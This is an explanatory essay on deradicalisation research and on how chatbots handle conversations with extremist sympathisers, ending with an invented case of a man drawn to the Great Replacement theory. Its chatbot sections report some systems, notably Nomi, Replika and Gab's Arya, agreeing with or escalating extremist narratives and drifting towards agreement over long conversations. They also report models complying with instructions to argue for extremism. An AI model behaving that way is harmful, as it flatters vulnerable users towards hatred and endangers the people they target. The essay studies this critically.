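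The messenger may also matter. In Barcelona, the men responded even though outside researchers presented the community's supposed opinion to them on a screen. This is encouraging for the use of chatbots, which would also be passing on other people's views. But the researchers had spent many months in the neighbourhood, and a supporter of Lashkar-e-Taiba may see less reason to trust an American company's model about what his neighbours think.

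A chatbot would also have to use real figures, which may not be reassuring. Of the 146 men in the survey, 27 were willing to join a militant group and 110 were willing to take part in violent protest. The researchers sought out supporters of jihad, so these figures do not represent the whole community. If a representative survey found the same pattern, reporting it accurately might discourage a man from joining a group but encourage him to take part in violent protest. The Barcelona experiment can't show whether higher ratings would have increased willingness, because the men already scored so close to the top of the scale on their sacred values that the researchers dropped that comparison.

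The most committed people may react to such information by rejecting the group instead of changing their own position. Atran reports that when his team asked fighters in Iraq to imagine that their group had abandoned a sacred value, the most devoted chose the value over the group. One Islamic State fighter said he would no longer trust the holy warriors if they compromised on Islamic law. If a man like him learned that his comrades no longer cared about the cause, he would probably see them as traitors. He might be more willing to hear that they still care about it but do not think it requires him to kill, which is closer to what the men in Barcelona learned about their neighbours.

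## How people leave extremist movements

People sometimes leave extremist movements after years of violence. Researchers distinguish two changes that can be part of leaving: disengagement, which means ceasing to take part in a movement, and deradicalisation, which means giving up its beliefs. A debunking dialogue addresses particular factual claims, so it could produce only part of deradicalisation. Its value depends on how often people leave because they have stopped believing a movement's claims, and on what happens to those who leave while still believing them.

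### Reasons in terrorist autobiographies

In *Why they leave*, Altier, Boyle and colleagues (2017) studied 87 autobiographies by people who had been involved in terrorist groups to learn why people leave. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the books were in English and dated from 1912 to 2011. The writers included propagandists, lookouts and bombers from left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious groups. The books described 185 periods of involvement and 170 departures.

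The researchers compared people who chose to leave with people who had no choice, for example because they went to prison. If both groups complained about their leaders equally often, such complaints would not explain why some people chose to leave.

Altier and colleagues divided the reasons for leaving into push factors, which are bad experiences inside the group, and pull factors, such as a job, a marriage or an amnesty. Push factors more often played a large role. The leading ones were disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, disagreements with leaders or other members, dissatisfaction with daily tasks, and burnout. Loss of faith in the ideology played some role in 29 per cent of decisions to leave. *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, a newspaper article that apparently draws on the same autobiographies, gives a figure of 16 per cent, but it seems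 to count only decisions in which loss of faith was the main reason.

Both figures suggest that most people do not leave because they have rejected the ideology. But the figures probably understate how often people changed their minds about facts. Suppose a bomber concludes that the bombings have turned his own community against the group. A researcher would code this as disillusionment with strategy, but the bomber has changed his mind on a question that evidence can answer, and he may still want everything the group wants. The same is true of a member who finds out his leader has been stealing.

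However, members usually learn such things from their own experience. A chatbot cannot tell a member what his commander did with the money, but it can discuss what is on the public record. Peace Science Digest recommends pointing out contradictions between a group's ideology and its actions, such as the Islamic State's killing of Sunni Muslim civilians it claimed to defend. The article adds that who delivers the message matters.

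Autobiographies may also understate how common pull factors are, since a man who leaves because he has a baby and finds work in a warehouse is unlikely to write a book about it. Those who do write have a reputation to protect. Some may find it easier to say that the leaders betrayed the cause than that the cause was wrong, which would make loss of faith look rarer than it was. Others may exaggerate their change of heart to win readers' forgiveness, and nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

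Interviews with former members suggest that doubt plays a somewhat larger role in leaving. Anja Dalgaard-Nielsen reviewed studies of people who left voluntarily and found that some did so when central claims of the militant narrative stopped making sense to them. Others left because they were disappointed in their comrades or leaders, or because their personal priorities had changed. Michael Kenney and Julie Chernov Hwang studied former members of Indonesian groups and of al-Muhajiroun, the British group whose recruits Wiktorowicz studied. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, they found that no single factor explained why people left.

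Information from outside a movement can also cause moral doubts. Some former far-right extremists described moral unease after watching television coverage of the casualties of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, according to *Desistance from Right-Wing Extremism*, a research summary from the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation. They had learned what violence for their cause looked like, though nobody had refuted any of their claims.

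### Leaving with the beliefs intact

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes disengagement as social and behavioural, and says a person who disengages rejects violence as a way to pursue a goal but may keep the same worldview. Similarly, many of the displaced Iraqis in Atran's fieldwork had turned against the Islamic State but still wanted a caliphate.

The article on the London Bridge attacker reports that some terrorists only pretend to hold their movement's beliefs because they want friendship, notoriety, money or excitement. A debunking dialogue might quickly get such a person to agree but have no effect on whether he stays in the movement.

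Beliefs still matter. *Returning to the Fight* used the same number of autobiographies and periods of involvement to study who went back to terrorism after leaving. The rate of return was fairly high, similar to the reoffending rate among ordinary criminals, except when a whole group had chosen to disarm. People who still held radical beliefs or still had ties to active associates were more likely to return. Older people and those from middle- or upper-class families were less likely to.

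Beliefs may therefore affect whether people stay out of a movement more than whether they leave it. A man might leave because he is exhausted, recover after a year, and still have all his old reasons to fight. If so, the best time for a debunking dialogue might be after he has left, when he is no longer surrounded by people who repeat the claims. But the evidence is correlational, and people who keep their beliefs may also have been more attached to the group in ways that an autobiography does not reveal.

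The same study found that marriage, children and employment did not commonly protect people from returning, at least in the short term. But the analysis controlled for beliefs and connections, so if marriage helps by taking a man away from his old comrades, the estimate leaves out that benefit. The finding means only that a wife or a job does little for someone whose beliefs and friends stay the same. Ordinary life could still draw people out by changing either.

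### Former white supremacists who still react

People can also give up the beliefs while other parts of the commitment remain. For *Addicted to Hate*, Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former American white supremacists, 68 men and 21 women, for four to more than eight hours each. They had spent 3 to 21 years in the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi groups, racist skinhead gangs or Christian Identity, a racist religious movement. Sixty-nine had a history of violent offending. All had left and rejected the ideology, some more than a decade earlier.

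Seventy-four of the 89 said leaving was substantially difficult. Sixty-two reported urges to return to hate or some kind of relapse, and 35 called hate an addiction. One man, called Carter in the study, said he had learned to hate in less than two years and needed nine to unlearn it.

The reactions ranged from brief feelings to open racism. Teddy, a former skinhead, still got goose bumps when he saw a swastika in a war film. Brent had married an African American woman but still enjoyed neo-Nazi rock music, though not the lyrics. Jackson had left more than 15 years before and become a civil rights activist. When he heard that his daughter was seeing a Latino, he raged at her about bloodlines until she cried, and he took about half an hour to realise what he had done. Bonnie, who had left recently, argued with a Mexican restaurant worker about a missing order, insulted her and gave a Nazi salute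 as she walked out, but was ashamed afterwards.

A debunking dialogue would have had little to correct in these people. Jackson already rejected the claim that white people face a planned extinction, and would presumably have given it a low rating on a belief scale from 0 to 100. His reaction came before he had time to think about what he believed. Simi and colleagues explain it as fast, emotional thinking that years in a closed group had made automatic. If they are right, someone could give a low belief rating after a dialogue and still feel a good deal of hostility.

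Reasons still had some use. Darren, a truck driver, said that when a driver he took for an illegal immigrant cut him off, he told himself that the man might just be having a bad day and that he himself was no longer the person he used to be. He had learned to supply this short counterargument without help. A dialogue might give people more of these, although Simi and colleagues found that such self-talk had mixed results.

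The researchers do not claim that hate is literally an addiction, and they acknowledge that people may use the language of addiction because it is familiar and makes them seem less responsible. The sample cannot show how common these reactions are, because the researchers found people through personal contacts, referrals from partner organisations and former extremists with a public profile. Someone who left easily and never spoke of it again would be hard to find this way. The study also had no comparison group. People who never joined a movement sometimes use ethnic insults when angry, so part of what looks like a remnant of extremism may be ordinary prejudice.

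### Rehabilitation of detained Tamil Tigers

The Tamil Tigers fought for an independent Tamil state in Sri Lanka from 1983 until the government defeated them in 2009. The government then held the surviving fighters in detention centres, where many enrolled in a rehabilitation programme. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) used the programme to test the significance-quest theory, which predicts that people need extremism less once they can gain respect in another way.

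According to the McCain Institute, Sri Lanka's rehabilitation programme for former Tamil Tigers offered education, job training and psychological and social support, none of which is an argument against the Tigers' ideology. In the first of two studies, Webber and colleagues found that extremism had fallen significantly after one year among detainees whose rehabilitation gave them lasting ways to feel that they mattered. Those who felt less insignificant afterwards supported extremism less and were less nostalgic for their time in the group. In the second study, people who had gone home after the programme expressed less extremism than comparable people in the community.

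This is some of the best evidence that meeting the need behind a commitment can weaken it without disputing the claims. The people studied had also belonged to an armed group, unlike those in nearly all the debunking experiments.

The Tigers' defeat could also explain the fall, however, because losing the war may have convinced fighters that armed struggle had failed, even without vocational courses. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* reports that extremism fell increasingly among those who received the full programme. This makes defeat less likely to be the only cause, since every detainee had lost the same war. But detainees were not assigned to the programme at random, so those who received more help may have been readier to change.

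Detainees also had an obvious reason to give moderate answers while the government was deciding their future. This is less of a problem in the second study because its participants were already free, but former Tigers might still have worried that the authorities would learn their answers. Their neighbours had less to fear from answering honestly, so the same gap between the groups could have appeared even if the programme had changed nobody's opinion.

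The evidence that feeling significant reduced detainees' extremism is weaker than the evidence that their extremism fell. Detainees may have become less extreme for some other reason, then felt better about themselves because they could imagine a future outside the movement. The researchers did not vary feelings of significance separately from the classes, counselling and contact with staff.

The Tigers' cause is also quite different from the "Great Replacement" theory. An independent state is a political goal that does not require belief in a secret plot, so a debunking dialogue would have had less to address. Although rehabilitation in Sri Lanka succeeded without debunking, debunking might still help someone whose case for violence depends on a false claim.

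### Counter-narratives and the outcomes they change

Counter-narratives are messages that contradict or displace extremist propaganda. Governments and charities have spread them for years through videos, advertisements and school lessons, usually with the same content for everyone.

Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-Narratives for the Prevention of Violent Radicalisation*, searched 2,063 records for tests of counter-narratives and found 19 studies in 15 publications. Twelve of the studies used random assignment. Most of the counter-narratives challenged hostile views of another group by showing members who broke the stereotype or people who behaved admirably. Only some offered an alternative account of events or used ordinary persuasion.

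CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, reports that counter-narratives reduced risk factors for violent radicalisation by 0.23 standard deviations across 11 studies, which is a small effect. If risk scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a counter-narrative would have a lower score than about 59 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

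The risk factors include hostile feelings and attitudes towards another group. These might make violence more likely, but a fall in them is not the same as a fall in anyone's intention to commit violence. The same message can also affect the two differently, as happened with animosity and support for violence in the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues. The 0.23 figure is therefore evidence that a message can improve attitudes, but it does not estimate how much violence such messages prevent.

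It would also be a poor estimate for people who already belong to a movement. CREST's *Countering Violent Extremism Interventions*, a report from a British research centre on security threats, cites a systematic review suggesting that counter-narratives might work in the early stages of radicalisation but are less able to change the views of some other people. This is consistent with al-Muhajiroun, where recruits were more open to argument before they accepted the leader's authority.

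The review is only a weak guide to debunking because so many of the tested messages relied on examples of admirable people. A debunking dialogue might do better because it is tailored. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue lowered belief more than a fact sheet did, but nobody has shown that this advantage extends to the risk factors in the review.

### Private messages to extremists on Facebook

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London counter-extremism organisation, has come closest to trying tailored conversations with real extremists. In a small 2015 pilot, former extremists sent private messages to about 150 Islamists and right-wing extremists. The results were promising enough for ISD to run a larger pilot with funding from Facebook. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes the larger pilot in detail.

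ISD compiled a list of more than 42,000 Facebook users who had commented on pages that attracted extremists, most of them on the far right. Software picked out about 7,000 whose comments seemed violent or dehumanising. Researchers read the profiles of 1,600 of them and selected 814 by looking for signs such as extremist profile pictures or friends in extremist networks. Former extremists, survivors of extremist attacks and professional counsellors wrote to as many of the 814 as they had time for.

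| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Share of everyone messaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a message | 569 | | 100% |
| Replied | 112 | 20% | 20% |
| Exchanged at least five messages | 76 | 68% | 13% |
| Showed a possible sign of change | 8 | 11% | 1.4% |

A fifth of the people contacted replied, which is a respectable rate for an unexpected message from a stranger. Islamists replied more often than right-wing extremists (26 per cent compared with 16 per cent), probably because they were much younger. Facebook delivered the messages to a secondary inbox that many older users may never have opened, so some of the 457 people who did not reply may have missed the message rather than refused to talk.

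Even so, four-fifths of the people ISD contacted never started a conversation, whereas most participants in the debunking experiments finished their dialogues. A dialogue's average effect on paid volunteers is a poor guide to what it would achieve if most of the intended audience ignored it.

Davey and colleagues found signs of change in only eight people. They counted anyone who wanted to continue by phone or in person, indicated that the conversation had challenged or changed their views, or suggested that it had improved their behaviour online. Two in five of those who suggested that they had changed their minds, so at most three people, stopped posting extremist content on their Facebook pages. Davey and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have moved to a private group.

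The evaluation had no control group, so some of these people might have lost interest anyway. The messages might also have hardened the views of others. Some recipients responded aggressively or blocked the sender, and Davey and colleagues could not determine how the contact affected them. ISD was evaluating its own programme, although it reported the small numbers openly.

A controlled trial would have been possible. If 3 per cent of such people stop posting extremist content over some period anyway, and messages raise this to 5 per cent, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. ISD had only 814 candidates, but it had examined fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 profiles its software picked out, and about half of those it examined qualified. The full list could have supplied roughly 3,500 people, though sending that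 many messages would have been harder than finding the people.

The conversations give some hints about what to say. The sender with the longest and most promising exchanges began by asking about the extremist material a person was sharing, then gently offered an opposing thought. More forceful senders got replies but saw fewer signs of change, and vague friendliness did not work well either. All eight promising conversations dealt openly with extremism, which is some evidence for discussing the ideology as well as building rapport. But the senders chose their own approach, and people who already had doubts may have been more willing to discuss extremism.

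Seven people asked and were told, as the rules required, that they were talking to someone from an intervention programme. All seven broke off contact or became hostile. In *Just the facts*, by contrast, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference to the effect. Those participants had agreed to take a survey, while the seven had reason to think a stranger had misled them. The seven were also suspicious enough to ask, so others might have reacted more calmly. Still, a programme that works only while people do not know its purpose is fragile, and a chatbot that states its purpose from the start may get far fewer replies.

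In *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, Blasiak (2026) finds that the evidence for long-term effects of online interventions is still weak. Blasiak also reports that practitioners want chatbots to support human relationships rather than replace them.

### Doubt and a place to go

Relationships may well be the biggest influence on whether people leave extremist movements. Members complain about leaders and comrades more than about doctrine, the programme in Sri Lanka offered skills and support, and ties to active associates make people who have left more likely to return. CREST's *A Systematic Review of Post-2017 Research on Disengagement and Deradicalisation* found that people who leave are always disillusioned with some aspect of the group, but that disillusionment may not lead them to leave unless they also see a safe and permanent way out. The offer of a way out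 has to come from someone they trust, and an offer from someone they distrust may prolong their involvement.

A chatbot from an American company is poorly placed to offer practical and personal support to a man leaving an extremist movement. It cannot house him, protect him from former comrades or attend his wedding.

The evidence that factual doubt helps people leave is thinner, partly because researchers have rarely looked for it. Someone who leaves in anger at his leader may have half accepted a good argument years earlier and forgotten where it came from, so he would give anger as his reason. Davey and colleagues say that the former extremists in ISD's network overwhelmingly describe a "seed of doubt" as hugely important in starting an exit. These people are relying on memory, and because they now work against extremism, they may like to think that conversations such as theirs matter.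 But they know more about leaving than most researchers do, and their account is consistent with the higher rate of return among people who keep their beliefs.

Altier and colleagues also found that people who were less committed to the ideology when they left were more likely to mention pull factors such as family or work, which could support a role for doubt. Perhaps a job offer is more attractive to someone who no longer thinks his people are about to be destroyed. If so, a dialogue that weakened that belief could help a social worker later, even if it had no visible effect at the time. But the autobiographies are equally consistent with the reverse order, in which a job or relationship came first and weakened the commitment.

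If people need both a reason to leave and somewhere to go, it makes little sense to ask which matters more. A dialogue alone would look useless for someone with no life outside the movement, as would a job offer for someone who still believes he is defending his children. Testing either one separately would show almost no effect, though the two together might succeed.

Existing programmes cannot settle whether discussing ideology helps people leave extremist movements, because they combine it with work, family support and therapy, and seldom assign any part at random. Many also vary by client. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (2025) draws on a systematic review of this kind of work. The results are often not public. Davey and colleagues cite British government figures showing that more than 300 people had completed the Channel programme with reduced vulnerability to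 extremism, but the government had not published how it measured the reduction or whether it lasted.

An exit programme could test whether factual doubt helps people stay out of a movement, without withholding help from anyone. Every client would get the usual mentoring and practical support, and a random half would also have debunking dialogues about the claims they gave as reasons for joining. If it does help, fewer people in that half should have returned to the movement after two or three years. The comparison would leave out people who never approached the programme, including any who might have been given their first reason to approach it by an argument.

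## Chatbots in conversation with extremist sympathisers

People who never approach an exit programme may still talk to a chatbot, which matters because prevention workers rarely meet anyone offline in the early stages of radicalisation, as Blasiak points out. But most of the differences between a private conversation at home and an experiment make persuasion harder.

In the experiments, researchers paid people to take part, asked them to state a belief and told the model to argue against it. Outside the experiments, users choose the chatbot and the subject, and can leave as soon as it disagrees with them. They may only want help defending a conspiracy theory. Unless the developer has planned for this, the model has no instruction to debunk the theory, and its training may favour agreement. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) cites an analysis of 47,000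 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot was ten times as likely to respond affirmatively to users as critically.

Researchers have described three ways in which people bring extremist ideas to a chatbot. Some come across the ideas by accident while asking about politics, some want confirmation of what they already think, and a few want reassurance about violence. The debunking experiments recruited believers, but not people who had come looking for confirmation. Visitors to the DebunkBot website came by choice, but to a site that advertised debunking.

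Ordinary users can also return to a chatbot every day. The man behind the 2021 attack at Windsor, who came to see killing Elizabeth II as a moral act, had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. According to Dukić and colleagues, the chatbot did not advocate terrorism but kept affirming his beliefs. A single eight-minute conversation is a poor guide to how a user might change after months of agreement or patient disagreement from a chatbot.

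### Ten chatbots and a simulated sympathiser

ISD, which also ran the Facebook pilot, published *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* in July 2026 with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. The study covers six widely used general-purpose chatbots, three companion chatbots designed for friendship or romance, and Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network scrutinised for its use by far-right extremists.

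Two analysts posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, at one of three stages: curious or aggrieved, firmly convinced, or wanting to act. Each analyst had one ten-turn conversation for every combination of chatbot, subject and stage, giving 180 conversations and 1,800 replies. Because each stage was a separate conversation, the study compares users at different stages and does not follow one user from curiosity to action.

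The analysts scored every reply from 1 (clearly rejects the harmful idea) to 5 (endorses or facilitates harm).

| System | Average risk score | Replies scored 4 or 5, out of 180 | Most common type of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 0 | Challenge with detailed guidance or resources (75%) |
| Grok 4 | 1.3 | 2 | Challenge with detailed guidance or resources (76%) |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 0 | Challenge with detailed guidance or resources (72%) |
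| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 | 2 | Challenge with detailed guidance or resources (62%) |
| Character.ai (companion) | 1.6 | 5 | Brief challenge (45%) |
| Llama, through Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 | Change of subject or vague answer (22%) |
| Gemini 3 | 1.9 | 14 | Challenge with detailed guidance or resources (51%) |
| Replika (companion) | 2.2 | 6 | Agreement without challenge (43%) |
| Nomi (companion) | 2.2 | 22 | Agreement without challenge (49%) |
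| Arya (Gab) | 4.2 | 162 | Encouragement or escalation (76%) |

The chatbots other than Arya challenged the user in 55 per cent of replies and agreed without challenge in about 20 per cent. One reply in 30 scored 4 or 5. Arya often added conspiracy claims that the user had not mentioned. Dukić and colleagues report that no system encouraged violence, but they counted 29 replies that encouraged preparing for warfare or forming vigilante groups, 26 of them from Arya.

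Several systems resisted extremist narratives less as the conversation went on. The average score, again excluding Arya, rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's rose most, from 1.4 to 2.9, and in some conversations it adopted a narrative it had rejected at the start. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a conversation in which Nomi stopped defending feminism after ten exchanges. Replika's average rose from 1.6 to 2.4 and DeepSeek's from 1.1 to 1.6, while Claude's did not change.

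The analysts may have caused part of this rise. After two fixed opening prompts, they could write their own, and they were told to press harder when a reply seemed inconsistent or accepted a harmful idea. Weaker chatbots therefore faced a harder test. Pressing this way resembles how a determined user behaves, but it makes the size of the rise difficult to compare between systems.

Dukić and colleagues conclude that companions carry more risk than other mainstream chatbots. Companions produced 33 of the 54 highest-scoring replies from chatbots other than Arya, but 22 of those 33 came from Nomi, and Gemini produced more than Replika and Character.ai combined. The analysts had also set up the companions as loyal, edgy and judgement-free friends who were honest and unafraid of the truth. Real users can do the same, but the general-purpose chatbots had no such instructions. With only three companions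 in the sample, the result is better evidence about Nomi than about companions in general.

The results by stage are more troubling for prevention. Excluding Arya, the chatbots agreed uncritically most often with curious users (25 per cent of replies, compared with 14 per cent for convinced users and 20 per cent for those who wanted to act). Curious people are probably the easiest to reach by argument, if al-Muhajiroun's recruits are any guide, so a good answer might have helped them most. The chatbots challenged users and offered detailed guidance or sources of help in 45 per cent of replies to the curious, but in 36 per cent of replies to users considering action, who need such help more.

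### Scores for replies, not for people

No real sympathiser took part in the ISD study. A chatbot could score 1, the safest rating, on every turn while a user became more convinced, and a reply with a poor score might change nobody's mind. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how such conversations relate to behaviour. Their finding that direct challenges were the safest type of reply is also partly true by definition, because the scale gives a 1 to replies that reject the harmful premise.

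Their statement that Claude was the only model that consistently de-escalated also describes only its wording, because there was no real user to calm down and its average score of 1.1 could hardly fall. Claude identified where the conversation was heading, redirected the user towards constructive action and suggested talking to someone he trusted.

A second test, a benchmark called Elevate, partly supports the better scores. In it, simulated users vulnerable to radicalisation talk to a chatbot over several turns. Digital Public Square built Elevate with the foundation of the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France began after the 2019 mosque attacks to remove terrorist content from the internet. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the expert panel checking the scenarios includes people who work directly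 with those leaving violent extremism.

Mackenzie Rice of the foundation described the results for 11 chatbots to Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. The best models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, almost never endorsed or introduced an extremist grievance, even when the user was very emotional. Some smaller and open-source models did worse. Elevate, like ISD, scores the chatbots' replies. The judges did not always agree on what counted as harmful, so a model failed a conversation if most of them decided it had.

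Both tests examined models under ordinary instructions, and different instructions can produce the opposite behaviour. Grok 4 challenged ISD's analysts in most of its replies, but it usually complied when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told it to promote a conspiracy theory. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A sympathiser who wants a chatbot to argue for extremism may therefore only need to ask one that complies.

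Dukić and colleagues want developers to test long conversations as well as single replies, and to publish more about the design choices that make a chatbot agreeable. They also want stricter safeguards for companion chatbots, and ask the British government to bring standalone chatbots fully within its online safety law. A study of chatbot replies supports these proposals fairly well. The researchers also suggest using chatbots for prevention, with human supervision and independent evaluation. The evaluation is essential because a well-worded reply does not show that a chatbot prevents extremism.

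### Practitioners and a planned referral tool

The people who might use such chatbots in prevention work are cautious. Blasiak reports that practitioners from violence prevention, youth work and deradicalisation, who took part in workshops and interviews in 2025, were unanimous that a chatbot should support rather than replace human relationships.

They also warned against covert persuasion. A client who discovers that a supposed person was a chatbot, or that a friendly conversation had a hidden purpose, may never ask for help again. ISD's Facebook pilot suggests that this danger is real, because seven people broke off or turned hostile after learning whom they were talking to.

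Their concerns centred on accountability, transparency and data, particularly who would run and monitor the chatbot and how it would handle what users disclosed. Without clear answers, users could reasonably suspect that it would be used to report them to the authorities. Some worried that a chatbot built on the norms of Western institutions would impose those norms on everyone else.

Practitioners do not yet agree on what the chatbot should do. German participants described online, transnational far-right networks in some western regions and older, locally rooted groups in the east. Organisations had no common threshold for stepping in. Blasiak therefore recommends limiting chatbots to early, low-risk contact for now. He does not give the number of participants, so "unanimous" may refer to a small group, and their views are professional judgements rather than test results. He describes the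 idea as largely untested in this field.

ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, is building something close to it. The company already works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When their systems flag a user as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine finds a suitable human service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (Reuters, 2 April 2026) reported that ChatGPT users who show violent extremist tendencies "will be directed" to human and chatbot-based deradicalisation support through a new ThroughLine tool.

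That made it sound as if the service had been agreed. In the version that Free Malaysia Today carried on 13 April, such users "could be directed in the future" to support, which fits the rest of the story better. In The Standard's fuller text, ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, says the company would like to move towards working on extremism. ThroughLine was in discussions with the Christchurch Call, which would give guidance while the company developed the chatbot. The technology was being tested and had no release date.

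Taylor expected the tool to combine a specially trained chatbot with referral to mental health services. He had not decided whether it would alert the authorities to dangerous users. Galen Lamphere-Englund, an adviser representing the Christchurch Call, hoped to offer it to gaming forum moderators, parents and carers as well. That might reach people who would never tell a chatbot about their politics, since someone else would notice their views first.

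Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that success may depend on follow-up and on the services users are referred to. Few crisis helplines train their staff to talk to a neo-Nazi about leaving the movement, so a network built for other emergencies may include services that are unprepared for these users. Reuters reported no outcome data, and Rice's later interview about Elevate contains none on real users. The number of referrals alone would not show whether the approach works. The developers would also need to know how many people contacted the service, how many stayed in touch, and whether they did better than similar people who received no referral.

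### A conversation after a lost job

An invented case illustrates which choices the evidence supports. Rob, a 41-year-old American, has lost his job at a packing plant. He tells a general-purpose chatbot that he had worked there for eleven years when the plant laid off forty people, and that the new shift is "all foreigners". He says the people online who call this the Great Replacement are the only ones making sense.

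The message contains a loss, an observation, a theory and the start of a new loyalty. A good reply might start, "Eleven years is a long time, and losing that job must be hard. What did the company tell you about why?" This reply acknowledges the loss without agreeing about who caused it.

The evidence for this opening is mostly indirect. In ISD's study, 39 per cent of the replies that offered counterarguments and 31 per cent of the brief challenges also showed emotional understanding. ChatGPT showed it in 43 per cent of its replies and never scored above 3. A chatbot can evidently be kind without endorsing the blame, but these figures do not show that kindness changes anyone's mind. In *Just the facts*, replies with less rapport worked about as well. Sympathy may still help keep Rob in the conversation, whereas keeping paid participants there was not a problem. This is a judgement, but it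 has some support from the Facebook pilot, where the sender who began by asking about people's posts had the longest exchanges.

The evidence better supports asking the question, because the debunking dialogues worked from each person's own reasons. Rob replies that the company blamed costs, but he says that the elites have planned this for years and that white people will be a minority by the time his daughter grows up.

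Now he has made factual claims, and the chatbot should answer them. It can confirm that he is roughly right about the projections, depending on how one counts people of mixed background. It can also say that a company may hire cheaper workers simply to save money, and that immigration policy has changed direction too often to look like one steady plan. It should not claim to explain why this plant dismissed Rob, because it lacks that information.

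This is the best-supported part of the exchange. The debunking dialogues worked because they presented evidence, and the theories that Rabb and colleagues tested included a version of this one. But the participants had agreed to take a survey, whereas Rob might leave when the chatbot contradicts him. Conceding that the projection is accurate may make him more willing to listen. Nobody has tested that separately, but the chatbot should concede it anyway to be honest.

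Rob then writes that he doesn't care who planned it and just wants his town to stay the way it was. Statistics can't refute that wish, and a chatbot that kept listing them would be answering a claim he has stopped making. It could ask what he misses most. If he names the plant's softball team or a closed main street, they can talk about those without treating his neighbours' ethnicity as the cause of the loss. If he says the town should belong to white people, the chatbot should say plainly that his neighbours have the same right to live there. Both replies are based on judgement, and the nearest evidence is not very encouraging, since Hopkins and colleagues found no visible gain from fitting arguments to election deniers' values.

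He next writes that nobody from work has called, but the men on the forum check on him every night. A chatbot is least able to replace this kind of support. It could ask whether any of the others who lost their jobs might like to hear from him, and offer to help him find out about unemployment benefits or retraining. The Sri Lankan programme and the research on leaving extremist movements suggest that work and company outside the movement matter, but neither tested suggestions from a chatbot. Attacking his new friends seems unwise, because Swann and colleagues warn that outside criticism of a group can backfire. Offering to be his friend instead would also be a mistake, given how two of the three AI companions behaved in ISD's tests.

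Finally, Rob writes that some of them are done talking, and that he knows where the new workers live. He may be boasting, but he has mentioned other people who might act, possible victims and a place. The chatbot should stop debating demography and ask directly whether he is thinking of hurting someone or himself. It should refuse any help that could be used for an attack, give him contact details for a crisis service, and urge him to contact the service or a person he trusts straight away. If anyone is in immediate danger, a human at the company should review the conversation at once.

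Support for this step comes from expert agreement. Participants in the Christchurch Call's workshops wanted models to refer users to professional help when they show lasting distress, fantasise about mass violence or express an intent to commit it. But human and AI judges could not score referrals consistently, so the foundation left those scores out of Elevate's pass rates. No trial shows that such a referral prevents violence.

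It is harder to decide whether the company should also tell the police. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning an attack, and that software catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Reporting every alert would send the police to thousands of people who were only angry. A specific statement like Rob's last one is much stronger evidence than an automatic flag, so a person should read it in context. But a high threshold for reporting can also fail badly. OpenAI had banned the account of the attacker in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, months earlier without informing the police.

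### The case against arguing, and the case against refusing

Some people will object that Rob's chatbot should never have discussed the theory, because debate makes an ideology look like a respectable position. This is a strong objection to replies that list points for and against the "Great Replacement" and leave the user to decide. ISD's analysts rated such replies worse than direct challenges, with an average of 1.8 compared with 1.2 to 1.4, although their scale favours direct challenges. The objection is also right about some subjects, such as whether immigrants have basic rights, which a chatbot should not debate as an open question.

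The objection that debating extremists gives their ideas legitimacy is weaker when a chatbot clearly refutes a claim in a private conversation. A public debate gives the extremist an audience, whereas a sympathiser alone with a chatbot has none and already knows the theory. Average belief also fell in the experiments on AI dialogues, when it should have risen if explaining why a claim is false made it seem more credible. However, those experiments did not measure whether participants came to see an extremist movement as more legitimate, and a sympathiser could still post a screenshot of an awkward reply on a forum. The chatbot should therefore state its conclusion early and not pretend to be undecided.

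The opposite worry is that refusing to talk sends people to a more agreeable system. Such systems are easy to find; Arya, for example, became available in Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026. According to the Reuters story in The Standard, sympathisers of militant groups moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms moderated more heavily under pressure from law enforcement. Taylor warned that governments could add to the danger by pressing platforms to cut off users in sensitive conversations. Dukić and colleagues point out that banning the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account did not stop the person from using other AI models and offered nothing that might have changed the outcome. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization*, Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation says models stripped of their safeguards are probably the biggest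 risk, and one that Elevate will not fix.

None of this shows how many people switch after a refusal, or that an argument would keep them from leaving. Someone who came for agreement can leave a chatbot that contradicts them as easily as one that refuses to answer. In the experiment after the Butler shooting, far more people quit the debunking dialogue than the chat about pets.

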